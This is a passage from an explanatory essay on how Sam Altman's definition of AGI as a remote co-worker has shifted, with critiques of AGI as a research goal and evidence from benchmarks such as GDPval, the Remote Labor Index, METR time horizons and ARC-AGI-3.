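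The change is less sudden than it looks. In *AI's big messaging pivot*, on the blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith recalls that Altman warned of "a new idle class" in 2014 and wrote in 2021 that the price of many kinds of labor would fall toward zero. But by 2024, Altman had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". Fortune (2023) reported that he had already said in June 2023 that AI was, for the time being, more likely to make workers "dramatically more efficient" than to replace them.

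Smith also sees commercial reasons for the new emphasis. AI had become unpopular with American voters, and OpenAI could present itself as friendlier than its rival Anthropic, whose leaders were still warning of job losses. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah on the "real possibility" that AI would displace human labor on a very large scale.

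Even if Altman is sincere, his post does not answer the objection, because it is about how OpenAI wants people to use AI, while the definition is about what AI can do. The two are compatible, since a law firm could give each of its lawyers an assistant capable of doing the lawyer's whole job. But OpenAI's customers decide whether to keep the lawyers, and a firm that could get the same work from a cheap machine would have a strong reason to let them go.

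The learning condition also weakens Altman's reassurance that people will find new work. After earlier inventions, people moved into new jobs that the machines could not do. An AGI that met his definition could learn the new jobs too, if they were done on a computer. That would leave physical work, which the definition excludes, and jobs where customers want a human. Smith cites the economist Alex Imas, who expects lasting demand for therapists, teachers and live performers, among others. Smith is a bit skeptical, because he has seen people pay extra for a driverless taxi to avoid dealing with a driver.

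Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their main goal, partly because a field can adopt a goal through incentives or luck, without good scientific or social grounds. Their example is the charter's definition, which they say reduces complex questions to economic value. Altman's definition is open to the same criticism, since it measures AI by what employers will pay for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object that people often describe AGI as "replacing" experts, and that the media repeat this without asking the experts.

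Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing one general goal with many specific ones and giving more say to the people whom AI affects. If the field must have a single aim, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings. Developers who follow Altman's definition would ask whether an AI tutor could do a teacher's job, while those who follow this proposal would ask whether it helps pupils learn, perhaps alongside a teacher.

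An obvious reply is that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that DeepMind's levels avoid some of the faults they describe, and they do not rule out further improvement. But they believe the term will encourage hype however carefully anyone defines it. The reception of Altman's sentence supports this view, since within days Futurism had presented his description of a machine as an announcement that he intended to replace normal people.

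Their case is stronger against AGI as a goal than against a definition used only as a measure. A labor union that dreads a machine able to do any remote job still has good reason to want to know when one arrives. But OpenAI cannot fully rely on this defense, because Altman has said the company exists to build AGI. If AGI means a machine that an employer could hire in place of a person, that goal is hard to reconcile with his promise not to build "entities to replace" people.

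## Do the AI systems of 2026 meet the definition, and does Altman still use it?

The AI systems of 2026 match or beat typical professionals at many computer tasks. The published evidence does not show that they can do "anything" a remote co-worker does, or learn a new job as a person would. Altman has largely stopped using the median human as his standard for AGI. Since 2025 he has compared AGI with highly skilled workers and then with inventors, while saying that the term hardly matters.

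### Altman's later descriptions of AGI

Altman told Bloomberg in January 2025 that AGI had "become a very sloppy term", as PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reported. He preferred to track progress with OpenAI's five levels, which run from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organization. He said each level would count as AGI to some people.

Altman's own rough definition in that interview set a higher bar than the one he gave in 2022. The forum thread *Interview With OpenAI's Sam Altman* (engine, 2025) records him defining AGI as a system that can do "what very skilled humans in important jobs can do". He left open whether that meant the full job or only part of it. He also wondered whether such a system could decide to become a doctor, and he thought many people would find an AI "AGI-ish" if they could hire it as a remote employee to be a great software engineer. His answer at Greylock had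 already included the doctor, the coder, the hiring and the remote work. He dropped only the phrase "median human", which made his definition more consistent because the phrase never fitted the jobs he named.

Time reported that Altman thought someone would probably develop AGI during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He also thought that the first AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, might "join the workforce" in 2025. In June 2025, at a conference held by the data company Snowflake in San Francisco, he compared agents to junior employees because people were assigning them work, checking it and giving feedback. He was describing products already in use, not AGI, and a junior employee whose work always needs checking falls short of the co-worker he described in 2022.

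By August 2025 Altman was backing away from the term AGI. He told CNBC after the launch of GPT-5 that it was "not a super useful term", according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is ‘not a super…* (2025). He also acknowledged that GPT-5 could not yet learn continuously on its own, as Sun (2025) reported in *OpenAI CEO Says ‘AGI’ Term Losing Relevance*. Three years earlier, at Greylock, he had described that ability as still to come. Fortune (2025) found his shift away from the term striking because the promise of AGI had helped OpenAI raise billions of dollars.

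According to Windows Central, Altman proposed on the Big Technology Podcast that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and move on to defining superintelligence. He said of AGI, "We never defined that," although OpenAI's charter defined it in 2018 and he defined it himself in 2022.

"We basically have built AGI, or very close to it," Altman said in early 2026 in Forbes' *The Alchemist of AI*, a profile by Richard Nieva. He took the claim back a few days later. Techmeme's *A profile of Sam Altman* quotes him calling it "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* gives his reason, that AGI would still require "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not think AGI was "anywhere close", as quoted in Aivora AI's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026*.

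In an interview that August for Heath's Time article *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system that it would call AGI by the end of 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). He also expected OpenAI's next model, Astra, to be the first that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and he called that "a very AGI-like thing".

In 2023 Altman had told Fridman that adding significantly to scientific knowledge was a condition for superintelligence. Now he treated invention as a mark of AGI. He did not say that AGI requires it, but few employees ever invent anything important, so this is a much higher standard than an ordinary colleague. He most likely changed the comparison because AI already matched ordinary workers at so many tasks that doing so no longer seemed remarkable.

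Even so, Altman kept belittling the term AGI. In an interview on the Sources podcast, which Sources' *Trailer* announced for 1 September, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also said it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) quotes him as saying the same week that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". On 1 December he told an Amazon Web Services conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be "the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe", according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

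### Brockman's "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In the spring, its president, Greg Brockman, had said that the company had "line of sight" to AGI (Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). At the launch he told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached it, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He could be this casual about AGI because OpenAI's main terms with Microsoft no longer depended on it.

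Brockman's reason was computer use, the model's ability to operate ordinary software as a person would, which is close to Altman's original idea. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he said Astra could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed". A remote co-worker does their whole job through such programs, and an AI that can operate them no longer needs a special connection to each one. In OpenAI's demonstration video, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it handled errands such as booking a tennis court. An employer would also want to know how often the model fails, which a staged video doesn't show.

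Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that AGI had arrived with Astra, but the researchers Information Age interviewed did not. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human mental abilities. He expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that nobody could establish the claim, because no definition or measurement of AGI is stable enough to judge it by, and a high benchmark score proves only that the model is good at that benchmark.

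Walsh judged Astra by a different standard from Altman's. An employer has no reason to mind that a model fails a children's puzzle unless the same weakness harms its work. Johnson's objection is harder to avoid, but it is somewhat weaker when testers compare a machine with people who already do a particular job. Two large tests make this comparison, and their results are very different.

### Work done at a computer

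OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test of AI systems on work from 44 occupations, including law, accounting, nursing and software development, in September 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its 1,320 tasks on their own work. Each task comes with instructions, any files it needs, and the professional's finished product, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Experts from the same occupation compare that product with the AI's without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

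Two equally good professionals would each win about half the time, so a score near 50% means the AI has roughly reached the level of the people who wrote the tasks. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first round, scored just under 48%. In April 2026 OpenAI reported about 85% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI designed the test and sells the model, but the grading was blind, so a gap that wide is hard to dismiss. On single, clearly described office tasks, AI passed the median professional well before Astra.

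The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance projects. The 240 projects came from 358 verified freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. They span 23 fields and represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The average project is therefore worth $600 and represents at least 25 hours of work. The fields include architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, using the standard of a paying client, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional.

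The top score rose from 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. Anthropic's Fable 5 led in July, and the company's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%. GPT-5.5, which matched or beat professionals in about 85% of comparisons on GDPval, did so on 6.3% of the projects in this index.

Both tests compare AI with a paid professional, so the difference must come mostly from the work itself:

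- **Length.** A GDPval task takes an expert about seven hours on average, while the freelance projects average more than three times as long and leave more room for a fatal mistake.
- **Kind of product.** Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. Many freelance projects require 3D models, animation or sound, and language models have had less practice with these than with text.
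- **Cost of a flaw.** A grader may prefer a well-argued memo despite a small error, but a single error can make a design useless. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* gives the example of an attractive window design with the wrong dimensions, which no client would pay for.

Altman's "anything" includes both kinds of work. A fair target on the Remote Labor Index is about 50%, because a second freelancer of equal skill would produce something worse than the first about half the time. July's best score, 16.1%, is far below that. No single freelancer could do all 23 kinds of project either, but that doesn't matter if the comparison is with the median worker in each field. The July score is already out of date. The best score had risen more than sixfold in nine months, and Astra came out two months later with much better computer use.

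Neither test includes the back-and-forth of normal work. The AI gets its instructions and delivers its product, and the task ends there. A real client might notice the wrong window dimensions and ask for a correction, which could take the AI a minute. Allowing such corrections would raise AI's scores. A real manager might also change the request halfway through or forget to mention something important, which would probably lower the scores.

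### Work that takes days or months

METR measures how long a task AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and records how often a model succeeds at each. It then fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long a person would take, and the model may finish much sooner.

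For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. A task that takes a person a few hours could therefore fail more than one time in five. The 14.5-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

Which horizon matters depends on how easy the work is to check. If a programmer can quickly test whether the code works, a model that succeeds half the time is very useful, because the programmer can run the model again. If nobody checks the work, even an 80% success rate is poor. Ten one-hour tasks in a row at 80% each would all succeed only about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power), assuming that the failures are independent and the model never goes back to fix one. The employer in Altman's definition would expect a co-worker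 to catch most of those errors.

Jarred Sumner's "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026) shows how much AI can do when its work is easy to check. Sumner created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Claude translated its roughly 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That is nearly 50,000 lines a day, far more than any human programmer could manage. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his own employer's product.

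However, a translation is an unusually favorable case, because the old program specified exactly what the new one had to do and the engineer could compare the two. Much of a programmer's job is finding out what people want. The supervising engineer also matters for Altman's definition, because Claude did the work of a large team of coders but still needed somebody to manage it.

A shop has no such answer key. Running one means choosing stock, setting prices and noticing what customers ignore, and the results of a bad decision may take weeks to appear. An AI agent that ran a shop in San Francisco reportedly lost about $62,000 in four months. This is only limited evidence against the agent, because many new shops lose money under human owners too. A fair comparison would give a typical shop manager the same premises, budget and four months. The case does show that an AI could make decisions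 for months without making the shop profitable, and an employer would probably be unhappy with that.

### Learning a new job

Current systems have the most trouble meeting the learning part of Altman's definition. A new bookkeeper gradually learns which clients pay late and which manager wants the figures by Thursday. A language model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, typically stay fixed while customers use it. It retains information between tasks mostly as text in saved conversations, notes and files, which other software adds to its input when needed.

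That can work surprisingly well. ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 successor to Chollet's puzzles, puts an AI into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. The AI sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has a few keys to press. Each game has at least six levels, and the first may take five moves while the sixth takes fifty. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30%. Nvidia then gave it a memory that survived when its working text filled up, and a supervising program that pushed it toward a new strategy whenever it repeated itself without making progress. With the same weights, it reached 100%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026).

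Chollet objected that Nvidia had used only the public demonstration games, and that a perfect score on those is not a perfect score on the benchmark. Astra's score also rose with added software, though. Forlini reports 66% with the benchmark's standard setup and 99.9% with an enhanced one. According to Information Age, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra and saw "meaningful progress" toward generalization but did not claim the model was AGI.

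Altman's definition does not require a co-worker to keep its knowledge in any particular place. If an AI could learn bookkeeping from a file of notes as well as a person learns it from experience, an employer would have no reason to object. Notes can record that a client pays late, but a skill such as reading an X-ray is hard to put into words, and a model that lacks it may not acquire it from its own notes. The games in ARC-AGI-3 also take a person only minutes or hours to learn, while medicine takes years.

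A better test would put a system into a job that its makers had not prepared it for, give it the training a new employee gets, and compare it with that employee after six months. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizons instead measure how well a system works before any on-the-job training.
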